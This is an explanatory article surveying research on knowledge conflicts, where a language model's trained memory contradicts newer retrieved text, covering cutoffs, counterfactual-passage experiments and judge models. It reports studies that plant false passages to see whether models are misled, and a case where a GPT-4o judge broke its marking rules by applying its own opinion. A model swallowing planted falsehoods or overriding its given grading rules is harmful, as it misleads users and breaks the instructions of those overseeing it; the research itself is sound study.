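# When a language model's memory contradicts newer retrieved information

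## What a frozen model knows and how new text reaches it

A large language model produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. It learns to do this from an enormous body of writing and absorbs facts in the process, so the prompt "The capital of Hungary is" will probably produce "Budapest". This learning ends some time before the model is released to the public. Because the world keeps changing, developers connect models to search engines and document stores, which give the model newer text when somebody asks a question. Sometimes the newer text contradicts a fact the model learned, which researchers call a knowledge conflict.

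It isn't obvious whether a model should rely on its memory or on newer text. When a footballer changes clubs or a government falls, the newer text is right and the memory is out of date. But web pages also contain mistakes, hoaxes and old news, and a model that always relies on what it has just read will repeat them.

### What the weights hold

A model's weights are the numbers, often billions of them, that determine its predictions. Training adjusts them a little at a time so that the predictions fit the training text better. Facts end up in the weights as a by-product, not as a list of entries that an engineer could open and correct. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, says it pretrained Claude Sonnet 5.5 on a mix of internet material, other datasets and text from other models, then gave it "substantial post-training" to make it an effective assistant. After that, the developer freezes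 the weights, and conversations with users don't change them. A model's parametric knowledge, or memory for short, is the information it can produce from its weights alone, without a document in its input.

A language model's memory is patchy. *Memory vs. Context?* (Fouilhé, Asher and Muller, 2026) tested 31 models on simple facts. In the Pythia family, a set of openly published research models, the share of correct answers rose from 13% in the smallest model tested to 53% in the largest. Pythia models with up to 2.8 billion weights got none of the book authors right, though models half that size got most capitals right.

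When a model repeats the wrong author from a passage, it may be following the passage against its memory, or it may have no remembered answer. Researchers who study these conflicts therefore first ask the question without a document and record the closed-book answer. *FutureBench* (2026), a set of 3,629 questions about dated events, includes this check even for events well before the tested models' training ended, because an event's date does not determine whether a given model can recall it.

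### A cutoff with blurred edges

The knowledge cutoff is the date after which a model's training data holds little or nothing. Developers usually state one cutoff, but Anthropic states two for Claude Sonnet 4.5. It trained the model on public information through July 2025, though the model's knowledge is most extensive and reliable only through January 2025. This gap probably exists because people keep writing about an event for years, so training data covers the last months before a cutoff thinly. Users may see only the later date. Anthropic's help page *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* gives July 2025 for Claude Haiku 4.5, whose reliable knowledge ends in February 2025.

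A model's effective cutoff is the date after which its answers get worse, and it has to be found by experiment. *LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues, 2025) uses 1,713 questions about news events from 2021 to 2025, chosen so that nobody could reliably have answered them before the events happened. It scores each closed-book answer from 0 to 2 and uses an algorithm to find sudden drops in the scores over time. Many models had more than one drop. Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 1.25 up to February 2023, 0.93 from then until December 2024, and 0.05 afterwards. Mistral's Mixtral-8x22B had three drops.

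Pęzik and colleagues suggest that the partial cutoffs may correspond to separate rounds of training. But eleven of the models, from nine different developers, have a drop within the same eight days of February 2023, and it is unlikely that nine companies all finished a training phase in that period. A shared web crawl or a shift in the difficulty of the questions would explain the drop more easily. The final drops are better evidence of a cutoff, because they differ from model to model and several fall close to the developer's stated date.

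A model's knowledge can also decline gradually. In *FinCutBench*, Li, Wan and colleagues (2026) wrote 200 multiple-choice questions on financial facts for every month from January 2023 to September 2026, and fitted accuracy over time to a curve with a high plateau, a decline and a low plateau. Claude Haiku 5.5's accuracy starts to decline in October 2025 and reaches the low plateau in June 2026. The date it reaches the low plateau varies by type of fact: March 2026 for market movements, June for industry news, and August for economic data and policy, one month before the benchmark's coverage ends.

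Asking the model what it knows does not help much. Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Don't Know What They Know*, collected 2,226 dated American facts (prices, economic statistics and interest-rate decisions) and wrote four prompts for each. One was a plain question. Another asked the model to recall the value and listed every candidate answer twice, once with "I know this value" and once with "I do not know this value". The other two asked for a prediction, one of them with an instruction to answer as of a past date. They computed overall accuracy on 1,340 of the facts. These were the prices and statistics that a model could not get right by repeating last month's figure, plus all the interest-rate decisions, which they scored so that always answering "unchanged" would earn only a third. GPT-5's accuracy was 76%, against 27% for guessing, but it chose an "I know" option for only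 38% of the full set. On the facts it said it did not know, it was still right 61% of the time. For Intel's closing share price in January 2021, for example, it chose the option that paired the correct figure, 55.51, with "I do not know this value".

Llama-3.3-70B, from Meta, overclaimed instead. Its accuracy fell to chance after the second quarter of 2021, but it kept choosing "I know" for another seven quarters. Underclaiming is at least as strong in newer models. Li and colleagues found that GPT-6 Astra got 53.8% of the January to September 2026 questions right when it had to choose an answer. When it could also choose "I don't know", it did so 96.4% of the time.

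| Model | Date stated by the developer | Measured end of knowledge | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | January 2025 | December 2024, with an earlier drop in February 2023 | Pęzik and colleagues, news |
| gpt-oss-120b | July 2024 | September 2023 | Pęzik and colleagues, news |
| Llama-3.3-70B | December 2023 | September 2023, with an earlier drop in February 2023 | Pęzik and colleagues, news |
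| Llama-3.3-70B | December 2023 | second quarter of 2021 | Qian and colleagues, finance |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16 February 2026 | June 2026 | Li and colleagues, finance |
| GPT-6 Astra | 30 April 2026 | June 2026 | Li and colleagues, finance |

The dates in the two rows for Llama-3.3-70B are more than two years apart. The two groups tested different material, news stories and monthly figures, and used different rules for locating the drop, so the model has no single effective cutoff. OpenAI's stated dates also err in both directions, falling before the measured dates for its two GPT models and ten months after the measured date for gpt-oss-120b.

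### One question, from user to answer

Suppose a user asks a chatbot which club a certain footballer plays for. He moved last summer, after the model's cutoff.

The operator of the product puts a system prompt before the question. This block of standing instructions often includes today's date and sometimes includes news. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) cites a reported system prompt for Claude, with a stated cutoff of November 2024, that said Donald Trump was inaugurated in January 2025.

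The next step is deciding whether to search. Some products search for every question. In others, the model decides by generating either a search request or an answer from memory. The wording of "Which club does he play for?" doesn't show that the answer can change, and Pęzik and colleagues warn that models with search tools may miss this kind of question. If the model answers from memory, the user gets the old club with no sign that it is out of date. Chatbots failed at this step after the capture of Nicolás Maduro, the Venezuelan leader.

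If the model searches, it writes a query, and the search engine returns a ranked list of pages. The list may be incomplete. Its dates are also unreliable, because site owners update pages without changing the publication date and add new sidebars to old articles. Paleka and colleagues searched for Nihon Hidankyo, the Japanese organisation that won the Nobel Peace Prize in October 2024, and limited the results to January to September 2024. One result was dated 14 January but highlighted the prize.

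The product then copies text from some of the pages into the model's input. This text is called the retrieved context, and the whole process is called retrieval-augmented generation. The model uses both its full input and its weights to write the answer. If the article gives the new club but the weights favour the old one, this is a context-memory conflict. An answer with the new club is called deference to the context, and an answer with the old one is called an override.

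Retrieval doesn't change the weights, so the next user's conversation starts with the old club again. *Knowledge Conflicts for LLMs*, a survey by Xu, Qi and colleagues (2024), concludes that such systems will inevitably run into conflicts. The alternatives also have drawbacks. Editing individual facts in the weights can make the model inconsistent with itself, and continuing to train it on new data is expensive and can erase what it learned before.

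### Three kinds of conflict, and who is right

Xu and colleagues sort knowledge conflicts into three kinds. Context-memory conflict, as in the footballer's case, is between the retrieved text and the model's memory. Conflict between documents occurs when, for example, the search returns a transfer report from August and a fan page that still lists him at his old club. Conflict within memory occurs when a model answers the same question differently depending on its wording, for instance because its training data contained both answers. Most research concerns the first kind. *Where Knowledge Collides* (2026), which tries to trace the third kind inside a model, identifies only two notable earlier studies of it.

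In practice, these kinds of conflict overlap. When a model reads both the transfer report and the fan page, the documents contradict each other, and only one of them matches the model's memory.

None of these labels settles which answer is true. For a single document set against memory there are four possibilities:

| | Document right | Document wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Memory right** | They agree, and either will do | Override: keep the remembered answer |
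| **Memory wrong** | Deference: take the document's answer | Neither will do: search again, or admit doubt |

Fouilhé and colleagues give an example in which a model should defer to the retrieved text. Argentina's men were football's world champions from 2022 until Spain beat them in the 2026 final, so a model with older training data would name the wrong champion without newer text. They also say a model should override the text when somebody has planted false information in the prompt. Researchers often create such cases with a counterfactual context, a passage written to support a false answer ("The capital of Poland is London"). A model should also override an outdated document, which was correct when written but is wrong now. Memory and the retrieved text can both be wrong, for example if a footballer has changed clubs twice since the model was trained and the article describes only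 the first move.

Xu and colleagues trace context-memory conflict to two main causes, changes in the world since training and misinformation in the documents. A model should rely on the context in the first case and distrust it in the second. They complain that some methods train or prompt a model to stick to the context while others do the opposite, because the designers do not say which cause they have in mind.

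### When the document should win

A little probability shows how to tell the cases apart. All the numbers here are illustrative. A retrieved article has the footballer at a new club, and the model remembers the old one. Put the chance that he has moved since the cutoff at 0.3. If he has moved, the chance that an article reports it is 0.9. If he has stayed, the chance that an article falsely reports a move is 0.02. Then:

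- he moved and the article is right: 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27
- he stayed and the article is wrong: 0.7 × 0.02 = 0.014

The odds that the article's answer is correct are 0.27 to 0.014, or about 19 to 1. That makes it about 95% likely to be correct, so the model should defer to it.

Now let an equally reliable article contradict the model on the player's birthplace. Birthplaces don't change, short of a rare correction to the record, so put that chance at 0.0001. The same sum gives 0.00009 to about 0.02, and the article's answer is less than 1% likely to be correct. The quality of the article is the same in both cases. The difference lies in the mutability of the fact, which means how likely a fact of that kind is to change over time. (Experiments on facts that changed in 2025 test whether models take it into account.)

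So always trusting the document fails on the birthplace, and always trusting memory fails on the club. Xu and colleagues reach the same conclusion: "Blindly being 'faithful' to context or knowledge is undesirable."

The other inputs can also change the answer a lot. If the chance of a move within a year is 0.3, the chance within three months is about 0.085, and the probability that the article is right drops from 95% to about 81%. A model that is wrong about its own cutoff or today's date will get this step wrong. If the article comes from a rumour site that often invents transfers, raising the chance of a false report from 0.02 to 0.3, the probability falls from 95% to 56%. The birthplace calculation also assumed that the memory was right, but the model may have learned the wrong town for an obscure player. If the chance of that is 0.05, the article is about 70% likely to be right, even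 though the birthplace never changed.

More documents help only if they are independent. Two independent articles of the same quality as the original would raise the probability of the birthplace claim to about 17%, and three would raise it to about 90%, but three sites that copied one wire story count as one article.

At 95% the model should just give the new club. At 56% it shouldn't state either club as fact, and it makes sense to search again or give both answers with their dates. Some researchers whom Xu and colleagues cite would have models routinely present the document's answer and the remembered one separately, so that the user can decide.

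## Experiments that altered the passage, and why they disagreed

Real contradictions between a model's memory and a newer document are hard to collect in bulk, so researchers began by making them. They took a passage that supported the right answer to a question, changed the answer in it and asked the question again. Between 2021 and 2024, some groups found that models ignored the altered passage and repeated what they had learned, while others found that models accepted almost any falsehood. Much of the disagreement comes from how each group built its passages and how it had trained its models to use them.

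### Swapped names

Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, took questions paired with a passage containing the answer. If the answer was a name, date or number, their software replaced every mention of it in the passage with another of the same type. In one altered passage, the United States declared war on Taiwan instead of Germany in April 1917. They tested T5, an older language model that they had trained further on Natural Questions, a collection of search queries, with one retrieved passage per question. They counted only the questions that T5 answered correctly from the unaltered passage.

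After the swap, T5 rarely gave the new answer more than half the time. It gave the old one up to 20% of the time, and a version trained on questions about news stories did so up to 75% of the time. Many other answers matched neither. The researchers summarised the balance as a memorisation ratio:

M = old answers / (old answers + swapped answers)

If 17% of the answers match the old answer and 47% match the swapped one, the ratio is 17/(17 + 47), or about 27%. The ratio excludes answers that match neither.

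The ratio was 29.5% on questions T5 had seen in training, 27.1% on new questions whose answers had appeared in training, and 1.5% on new questions with unfamiliar answers. So most of this "memory" consisted of answers T5 had learned while training on the task, not general knowledge of the world like a chatbot's. Larger versions relied on it more, with the ratio on familiar answers rising from under 15% to at least 50% as the model grew from 60 million weights to 11 billion.

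The ratio also rose when the training passages often lacked the answer, because T5 learned to answer without them. When Longpre and colleagues added altered passages to the training data, the 27.1% fell to 1.9%.

Chen, Zhang and Choi (2022), in *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts*, repeated the experiment with up to 100 passages per question, swapping the answer in all of them. Their main model, the T5-based Fusion-in-Decoder, had a ratio of 14.1% on Natural Questions when trained and tested with one passage per question, and 3.6% when trained and tested with 100.

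The ratio depended on how the models were trained, and hardly at all on the number of passages at the test. When Chen and colleagues trained models on many passages and then tested them with one, the ratio was 0.4% after training on 50 passages and 1.5% after training on 100. A single retrieved passage contained the right answer 48.5% of the time, so a model trained on one passage often had to fall back on memory. With 100 passages, the answer was there 88.7% of the time, and copying it nearly always worked.

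When they altered only some of the passages, so that the documents contradicted each other, the models tended to choose the answer that matched their memory.

### Fluent falsehoods

Swapping a name in a passage can leave clues to the original answer. In *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023) gave ChatGPT a passage saying that London was the capital of the USA and had the Washington Monument. When asked for the capital, ChatGPT answered Washington D.C. This was a sound reading of the passage, because the mention of the monument still pointed to the original answer.

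The researchers therefore had ChatGPT write contradicting passages from scratch. For each question, the model being tested answered from memory and gave some background. The researchers chose a different answer of the same kind, and ChatGPT wrote a passage supporting it. A separate model checked that each passage supported its answer. The researchers also showed each tested model its own background text and dropped any question on which the model then changed its answer. This removed 4.7% of ChatGPT's questions from PopQA, a set about people, places and works with Wikipedia pages. In the main test, models chose between the remembered answer, the contradicting one and "uncertain".

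The commercial models mostly kept their answers when they read the swapped passages. With the fluent passages, ChatGPT's memorisation ratio was 3.7% and GPT-4's was 8.9%. This comparison is the best evidence that passage quality matters, because the same models read both kinds.

However, some of the contradicting passages were true. ChatGPT's closed-book answers to PopQA were wrong about as often as they were right, and Xie and colleagues kept the wrong ones in the test. For example, one passage correctly named Otto Preminger as the producer of *The Cardinal*, while the model had given a different name from memory.

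When the researchers added a passage supporting the remembered answer, the models moved back towards memory. With one passage on each side, ChatGPT's ratio rose to 43.0% and GPT-4's to 65.4%. With two on each side, the ratios were 63.3% and 75.4%. Xie and colleagues call this confirmation bias, but the evidence for bias is mixed. Two equally good passages that contradict each other cancel out, so a model with a reliable memory should go back to its original answer. At 43.0%, ChatGPT was still choosing the contradicting answer more often than its own. The evidence is stronger for GPT-4, which kept its answer half the time even with two passages against it and one in favour, although its closed-book answers to PopQA were wrong 48.7% of the time.

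The order of the passages had an effect that is harder to defend, because the order was arbitrary and unrelated to which passage was true. PaLM2, a Google model, had a ratio of 38.6% when the passage supporting its memory came first and 72.2% when it came second. Llama2-7B's ratio rose from 33.3% to 82.8%, while GPT-4's hardly changed.

### Small lies and large ones

Wu, Wu and Zou (2024), in *ClashEval*, collected 1,294 questions about drug doses, Olympic records, news stories and facts from Wikipedia, and varied how wrong the answer in each question's passage was. They multiplied numbers by factors from 0.1 to 10 and moved years by up to a century. They changed names to three different degrees, so "Bob Green" could become "Rob Greene", "Bilgorn Grevalle" or "Blob Lawnface".

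Models followed small changes more often than large ones. For example, the original passage gave the maximum daily dose of olanzapine, an antipsychotic, as 30 mg, and GPT-4o answered 20 mg without the passage. When the altered passage gave 45 mg, GPT-4o answered 45 mg. When it gave 3 mg or 300 mg, GPT-4o answered 20 mg.

Models also followed the passage less often when they were more confident in their own answers. Wu and colleagues measured confidence as the probability a model assigned to the answer it gave without the passage. When that probability rose by ten percentage points, the rate of following the passage fell by 1 to 4.5 points, depending on the subject.

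Unlike a test made only of false passages, ClashEval also covers the opposite case, in which the passage is right and the memory is wrong. That makes it possible to tell good judgement from plain reluctance to change an answer:

| Model | Followed the passage when only the passage was right | Followed the passage when only memory was right |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 90.1% | 31.3% |
| Claude Sonnet | 88.1% | 40.1% |
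| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 86.0% | 49.0% |
| GPT-4o | 90.3% | 60.8% |
| GPT-3.5 | 84.1% | 62.6% |
| Llama 3 | 79.3% | 52.9% |

Claude Opus and GPT-4o accepted true corrections equally often, but GPT-4o accepted about twice as many false ones. A model can therefore resist false corrections without learning less from true ones. Part of the gap between the columns is probably because models are more confident about things they know, and they accept the passage's claim less often when they are confident.

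Wu and colleagues used this to build a simple correction. They ranked the model's confidence in its answer from memory and in its answer after reading the passage, each against its usual level, and kept the answer with the higher rank. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 61.5% to 75.4%, but the rate at which it kept a wrong answer from memory also rose, from 2.1% to 8.5%.

Adding documents did not make the models more likely to follow the retrieved text in this experiment. With four more documents on similar subjects in the input, GPT-4o followed the false value 38.3% of the time, down from 58.2% in the matching one-document test. Claude Opus followed correct passages 77.8% of the time, down from 90.1%.

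### Real documents against wrong memories

Kortukov, Rubinstein and colleagues (2024), in *Studying Large Language Model Behaviors Under Context-Memory Conflicts With Real Documents*, reversed the design by using genuine passages to correct wrong memories. For example, a model answered from memory that Nikola Tesla contracted malaria in 1873, but the correct answer in the passage was cholera. They used six sets of questions and kept only the questions where the model's answer without the passage was wrong and the passage contradicted it.

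Their main results cover Llama2-7B and two Mistral models, which kept the wrong answer in 0.1% to 6.2% of cases, depending on the model and the question set. Llama2-7B gave the correct answer 77.0% of the time on average. In most of the remaining cases it gave a new answer that the scoring program marked wrong. The researchers read 100 such answers from Mixtral, the larger Mistral model, and found that 42 were merely in the wrong format. Another 23 were correct but marked wrong because the program had missed a match or the answer key was wrong.

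Poor scoring can overstate how often models keep an answer that the passage contradicts. When Kortukov and colleagues skipped the filtering and required exact wording, so that "Napoleon's" no longer matched "Napoleon", the share of answers Llama2-7B kept on Natural Questions rose from 1.4% to 7.3%. Many of those answers were already correct and did not need to change.

The instructions also favoured the document. The researchers picked the prompt that gave the highest reading accuracy for each question set, and for four of the six, that prompt included an instruction to extract information "directly from the context". So the low rates show that models can accept a correction when told to use the document, but not what they would do without that instruction.

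In the failures that remained, the passage often mentioned the model's old, wrong answer in some other role. For example, one passage reported that Coldplay headlined the Super Bowl 50 halftime show with Beyoncé and Bruno Mars as guests, and the model kept its answer of Beyoncé. The old answer appeared in the passage for 32% to 88% of Llama2-7B's failures, compared with 5% to 28% of all questions.

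To test whether a mention of the model's wrong answer in the passage led the model to keep that answer, Kortukov and colleagues added the wrong answer to the end of the passage under the words "Unrelated text". Llama2-7B then kept its wrong answer 12.5% of the time on Natural Questions, up from 1.4%. Blanking out every mention of the wrong answer instead lowered the rate from 1.4% to 0.7%. This matters for news because a report of a change usually mentions the old facts. For example, an article about a footballer's transfer will almost always name the club he left.

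### The three regimes

Jeripity Venkata (2026) proposed in a May preprint, *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, that the earlier groups had disagreed because they were studying three different situations. Jeripity Venkata, an independent researcher working alone, spent about $110 on 9,970 calls to five models.

In the first regime, the model sees one document and nothing prompts it to recall its own answer. The predicted result is that the document's quality should decide the outcome and the strength of the memory should matter little. In the second, memory and document compete openly, for instance because the model has already stated its answer. Models are predicted to resist the document more on facts they met often in training. In the third, the instructions specify which source the model should follow.

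To test this, Jeripity Venkata took 450 questions from PopQA and split them into three groups of 150 by how often people view the subject's Wikipedia page, as a stand-in for how well a model knows the fact. The false text was a single sentence naming a random person or thing of the right type, such as "The director of Supercock is David Nutter". (Gus Trikonis directed this obscure film.) Each model answered four times:

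- with no document
- with the false sentence in front of the question
- with the false sentence after a reminder, in the same message, of what the model had answered
- in a conversation where the model's own answer stood as its previous reply, followed by the words "New source disagrees", the false sentence and the question again

The last version left out six questions with unsuitable false answers, so this part took 8,970 calls in total. Another 1,000 calls used 100 questions to test the effect of instructions. One prompt told the models to use only the document. The other warned that the document might contain errors and told them to use their own knowledge.

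| Model | Correct with no document | Followed the false sentence alone | Followed it after answering first | Followed it when told to use own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 62.0% | 98.4% | 84.0% | 6.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.0% | 99.1% | 85.1% | 7.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 46.2% | 97.6% | 96.0% | 11.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 49.1% | 84.7% | 72.5% | 50.6% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 39.6% | 96.0% | 53.4% | 70.8% |

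The prediction for a lone document held for four of the five models, which followed the false sentence almost regardless of how famous the subject was. Llama followed it 94.7% of the time for obscure subjects but 72.0% of the time for famous ones. Some of the sentences Llama rejected were absurd, such as one that made an Assyrian king the father of the American senator Rand Paul.

The prediction for open competition also held for four models. After answering first, Claude followed the false sentence 95.3% of the time on obscure subjects and 71.7% on famous ones, and GPT-5.5 did so 94.6% and 71.0% of the time. The preprint's discussion of safety wrongly attributes the 94.6% to the famous facts. Gemini's rate barely changed with fame, and its small trend disappeared when the analysis counted hedged answers as a separate outcome.

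Instructions had the largest effect. When told to rely on the document, every model almost always followed it. When told to use their own knowledge, the three commercial models followed the document at most 12% of the time, but the open-weight models, Llama and DeepSeek, obeyed this instruction much less reliably. The subject's fame still mattered when models were told to use their own knowledge. Claude followed the document 11.8% of the time on obscure subjects and never on famous ones.

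Jeripity Venkata attributes the extra resistance in open competition to the model having already committed to an answer, but the conversation also included the words "New source disagrees", which may have made the models less likely to accept the sentence. Repeating the experiment without those words would separate the two explanations.

The other problem is that the models often didn't know the answer. Without a document they were right on only 40% to 62% of the questions, and presumably on fewer of those about obscure subjects. The effect of fame may therefore partly reflect how often the model remembered an answer at all. Llama's results fit this explanation. In the version with a one-message reminder, it followed the false sentence on 83.0% of the questions it had got wrong without a document, and on 56.6% of those it had got right. *Choosing a Side is not Enough* (2026) avoids the problem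 by sampling five answers per question without a document and testing conflict only on questions that each model answered correctly.

### Does the scheme explain the old results?

Jeripity Venkata lists four contradictions in earlier work that the three regimes are meant to resolve. In the main one, Longpre and colleagues' models supposedly ignored the document 47% of the time, while Xie and colleagues' models followed it 96% of the time. The proposed explanation is that swapping names makes passages incoherent.

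The 47% looks like a misreading. In Chen and colleagues' summary of the 2021 experiment, 47% of answers followed the altered passage and 17% kept the old answer. Coherence probably explains part of the remaining disagreement, since Xie and colleagues showed both kinds of passage to the same models. Jeripity Venkata acknowledges never comparing the two kinds. In the new experiment, however, a single sentence with no supporting detail swayed most models almost every time, which suggests that a false passage doesn't have to be persuasive and may only have to avoid contradicting itself.

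Coherence also doesn't account for how T5 was trained. The 2021 models had learned from single passages that often lacked the answer, and the answers they kept giving despite the passage were mainly ones they had seen in training. The three regimes don't cover either of these facts.

A second contradiction is between two results from the same paper. Xie and colleagues found that models accept a lone document but resist when the evidence is mixed, and they explained the difference. The preprint credits one of these results to a work by Augenstein, but the identifier in its reference list belongs to Xie and colleagues' paper.

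The third concerns Chen and colleagues' finding that models given many passages rarely relied on memory. Jeripity Venkata argues that a large volume of evidence overwhelms memory. But models trained on 50 or 100 passages relied on memory just as rarely when they were given only one, so this explanation is wrong. The fourth, which *Task Matters* (2025) examines, is that different tasks call for different sources.

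The one-message reminder ("You said...") was supposed to create open competition, but Claude, GPT-5.5 and Gemini kept following the document at nearly the same rate as before. Jeripity Venkata concludes that researchers who use such reminders may be studying the lone-document case. That may be true, but the scheme's prediction becomes very hard to refute if a test that fails to show the predicted pattern can be moved to another category. An independent test of whether a model's memory is active, chosen before looking at its answers, would fix this.

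The earlier experiments mostly fit into the three regimes. Grouping them this way is still useful, since it shows that two studies can disagree simply because one asked for the closed-book answer in the same conversation, or because their prompts differed by a sentence. GPT-5.5 followed false text 98% of the time under one prompt and 6% under another, so a rate of deference means little without the prompt that produced it.

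### What false passages can show about true news

When an experimenter contradicts a model's correct memory with a false passage, following the passage is always a mistake. A model that often does so is easy to mislead, but the test can't show whether it is bad at recognising newer information.

ClashEval comes closer because it also tests the same models with true passages against wrong memories. But most of its true passages filled gaps in memory, such as a census year for an Iranian village, rather than reporting a change. The same is true of the example about Tesla's cholera in the experiment with real documents. Kortukov and colleagues do report signs that wrong answers in the text become a larger problem when knowledge changes.

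The cues that helped models reject falsehoods could also lead them to reject real news. A large difference from the remembered value is a good reason to doubt a drug dose that is ten times too high, but a poor reason to doubt that a share price has collapsed. This cue hardly applies to a footballer's club, because his real new club is no more similar to the old one than a made-up one would be. Confidence in the remembered answer can also mislead, because a model is likely to be most confident about famous people, whose jobs and clubs change too.

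False passages also tend to lack the signs of a real change. An article about a player's transfer has a date, names the old club and describes the move. "London is the capital of the USA" presents the new answer as though it had always been true. A model could sensibly reject that sentence and accept a dated report that a government had moved its capital.

The experiments that altered passages mostly did not account for whether a fact was likely to change over time. Jeripity Venkata tried to approximate this by counting how often people had edited each subject's entry in Wikidata, the database behind Wikipedia's fact boxes. The counts did not predict whether a model would resist the altered passage, but they included every edit to the entry, not just edits to the fact being tested, and PopQA asks mainly about directors, authors and genres, which don't change. A proper test would compare real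 changes since the models were trained with invented changes to facts that have stayed the same.

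## Experiments that varied the task and the source of the contradiction

How a model should handle a contradiction depends on what the user wants done. Someone who asks a model to copy a quotation wants the exact words, even if they are false, while someone who asks it to check a student's essay wants it to use what it knows. Most of the experiments with altered passages used only one task, answering a question about a text. *Task Matters*, by Kaiser Sun, Fan Bai and Mark Dredze of Johns Hopkins University, kept the contradiction fixed and changed the task. Another group varied whether the contradicting claim came from a document or from the user.

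### One contradiction, five tasks

The Johns Hopkins researchers started with questions that have two or more answers supported by genuine passages. One question is about the most common occupation in the village of Kodimunai. According to one passage, many residents fish, and according to another, many work in fields like IT, medicine and engineering.

To find out which answer a model held, they asked it, in several wordings, whether each answer was correct. They kept a question only if the model always accepted one answer and rejected the other. Of nearly 13,700 questions, 177 passed this filter for OLMo2-7B, a small open model, and 7,250 for GPT-5.2. The filter is weaker than a closed-book test, because a model may recognise an answer it couldn't recall.

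Each question then came with a passage that supported the model's answer, contradicted it plausibly or contradicted it implausibly. The plausible contradictions were genuine passages supporting the other answer. For the implausible ones, GPT-4o rewrote a passage so that it contradicted common knowledge or logic. For example, a model might answer that flying boulders cut the grooves on Phobos, a moon of Mars. A plausible alternative is the pull of Mars's gravity, and an implausible one is a dance party among tiny aliens.

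The models had five tasks:

- copy the sentence that answers the question
- answer from the passage alone
- ignore the passage and answer from memory
- combine the passage with memory and name both answers
- read two passages, one for each answer, and name both answers

All the tasks except the first were multiple-choice. The table gives results on the first four for Qwen2.5-14B, an open model from Alibaba. The copying and combining rows show F1 scores, which give partial credit, and the other two rows show the percentage of correct answers.

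| Task | Agreeing passage | Plausible contradiction | Plausible contradiction with an explanation | Implausible contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy | 78.4 | 79.5 | 82.8 | 81.2 |
| Passage only | 87.4 | 70.2 | 85.5 | 41.6 |
| Memory only | 76.7 | 25.7 | 4.1 | 48.4 |
| Combine both | 89.9 | 62.7 | 63.7 | 61.1 |

Contradictions did not hurt copying, but they hurt both single-source tasks. The model's memory therefore influenced answers that should have come from the passage, and the passage influenced answers that should have come from memory.

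The combining scores make the models look better at combining answers than they are. Naming only one of two right options would earn an F1 of about 67, so we would expect a score like 62.7 from a model that usually picks one side. Qwen2.5-14B named exactly the two right options in 2.1% of the plausible cases, and the other four open models did so in at most 0.5%.

The evidence for the passage-only result is weaker than the researchers suggest. They report that every model did best with agreeing passages, and that firmer or softer instructions did not change this order. But in their test of instructions, when the wording was neutral, Mistral-7B scored 44.8% with agreeing passages and 57.5% with plausible contradictions. They also write that GPT-5.2 had the largest gap between agreeing and implausible passages, about 31 points, but Qwen2.5-14B's gap was 46 points.

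### What plausibility changes

GPT-5.2's memory-only score was 89.2% with an agreeing passage, 71.8% with an implausible contradiction and 33.7% with a plausible one, even though the prompt told it to "ignore everything given to you". The size of the drop therefore depended on how plausible the contradiction was.

The score also measures failure to follow the instruction more than factual error. The answer key was whatever the model had endorsed earlier, and a genuine passage supported the contradicting answer. A low score shows that the model didn't ignore the passage when told to, which matters to anyone who relies on such an instruction, but GPT-5.2's answers were not necessarily false. Its score was not unusually low either, since only Qwen2.5-7B, at 48.5%, did better with plausible contradictions.

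This seems hard to reconcile with Jeripity Venkata's test of the three-regimes scheme, in which GPT-5.5 followed a false sentence only 6.1% of the time when told to use its own knowledge. The models differ, but the passages probably matter too, since that test's bare sentences with random names are closer to the implausible passages here.

In the memory-only task, all six models resisted implausible passages better than plausible ones. In the passage-only task, Qwen2.5-14B followed implausible passages much less often than plausible ones, but Mistral-7B followed them somewhat more often (38.2% against 28.5%).

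When the models read two passages, they scored higher if the contradicting one was implausible. The answer key required them to give both answers, including the implausible one. In the researchers' example of an implausible passage, the United States Navy adopts the Whitehead torpedo in 1752, about 140 years too early. Giving that answer is a strange thing to reward, because a good assistant would leave the date out or warn about it.

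### Explanations and repetition

The researchers also had GPT-4o add an explanation to the plausible contradictions. For Kodimunai, it wrote that better education and closeness to cities had moved people from fishing into the professions. The explanations raised Qwen2.5-14B's passage-only score from 70.2% to 85.5% and cut its memory-only score from 25.7% to 4.1%. These were the largest changes among the open models, but OLMo2-7B's passage-only score fell slightly.

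Both changes occur because an explanation makes the model rely more on the passage, whatever it is instructed to do. This raises the model's score when the answer counted as correct matches the passage and lowers it when that answer matches the model's memory.

Explanations also make a passage longer, so the researchers tested the effect of length separately by repeating the plain passage until it was about as long as the explained one. Repetition helped the passage-only task at least as much as an explanation did. According to the paper's abstract, repetition harms tasks that need memory, but the detailed results show only mild harm in the memory-only task.

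When a model had to report both sides, repeating a passage reduced errors overall, but a larger share of the remaining errors favored the repeated passage. In the two-passage task, answers that gave only the contradicting side rose from about 23% to 48% of all errors. Search results that include the same wire story several times could have a similar effect.

### When a model marks the answers

Developers often use one model, called a judge, to grade another model's answers. The judge usually receives the question, a reference answer and the answer to grade. This is a passage-only task because the judge should compare the answer with the reference and ignore its own opinion.

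*Task Matters* compared GPT-4o's marks with those of two people on 50 answers. Cohen's kappa, which corrects agreement for chance and equals 1 when two markers always agree, was 0.90 between the two people and 0.79 between GPT-4o and the people. In one case, the question was whether you can treat a toothache at home, and the reference answer was yes. The marked answer also said yes, but it repeated a passage's advice to sand the tooth and apply motor oil. GPT-4o marked it incorrect because the advice was dangerous, which broke the marking rules, under which it was not supposed to check facts.

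The same tendency could make a judge reject a correct answer about recent news. For example, suppose the reference and the answer both name Spain as the men's football world champions, but the judge's training ended while Argentina held the title. A judge that relies on its memory instead of the reference will mark the answer wrong.

The nearest tested case is in *Judging Against the Reference* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026), which replaced correct references with wrong ones. The paper tested 13 judges on four sets of questions, pairing each reference with one answer that matched it and one that didn't. In its opening example, the reference and the answer both named the racing driver Lando Norris, but the judge marked the answer incorrect.

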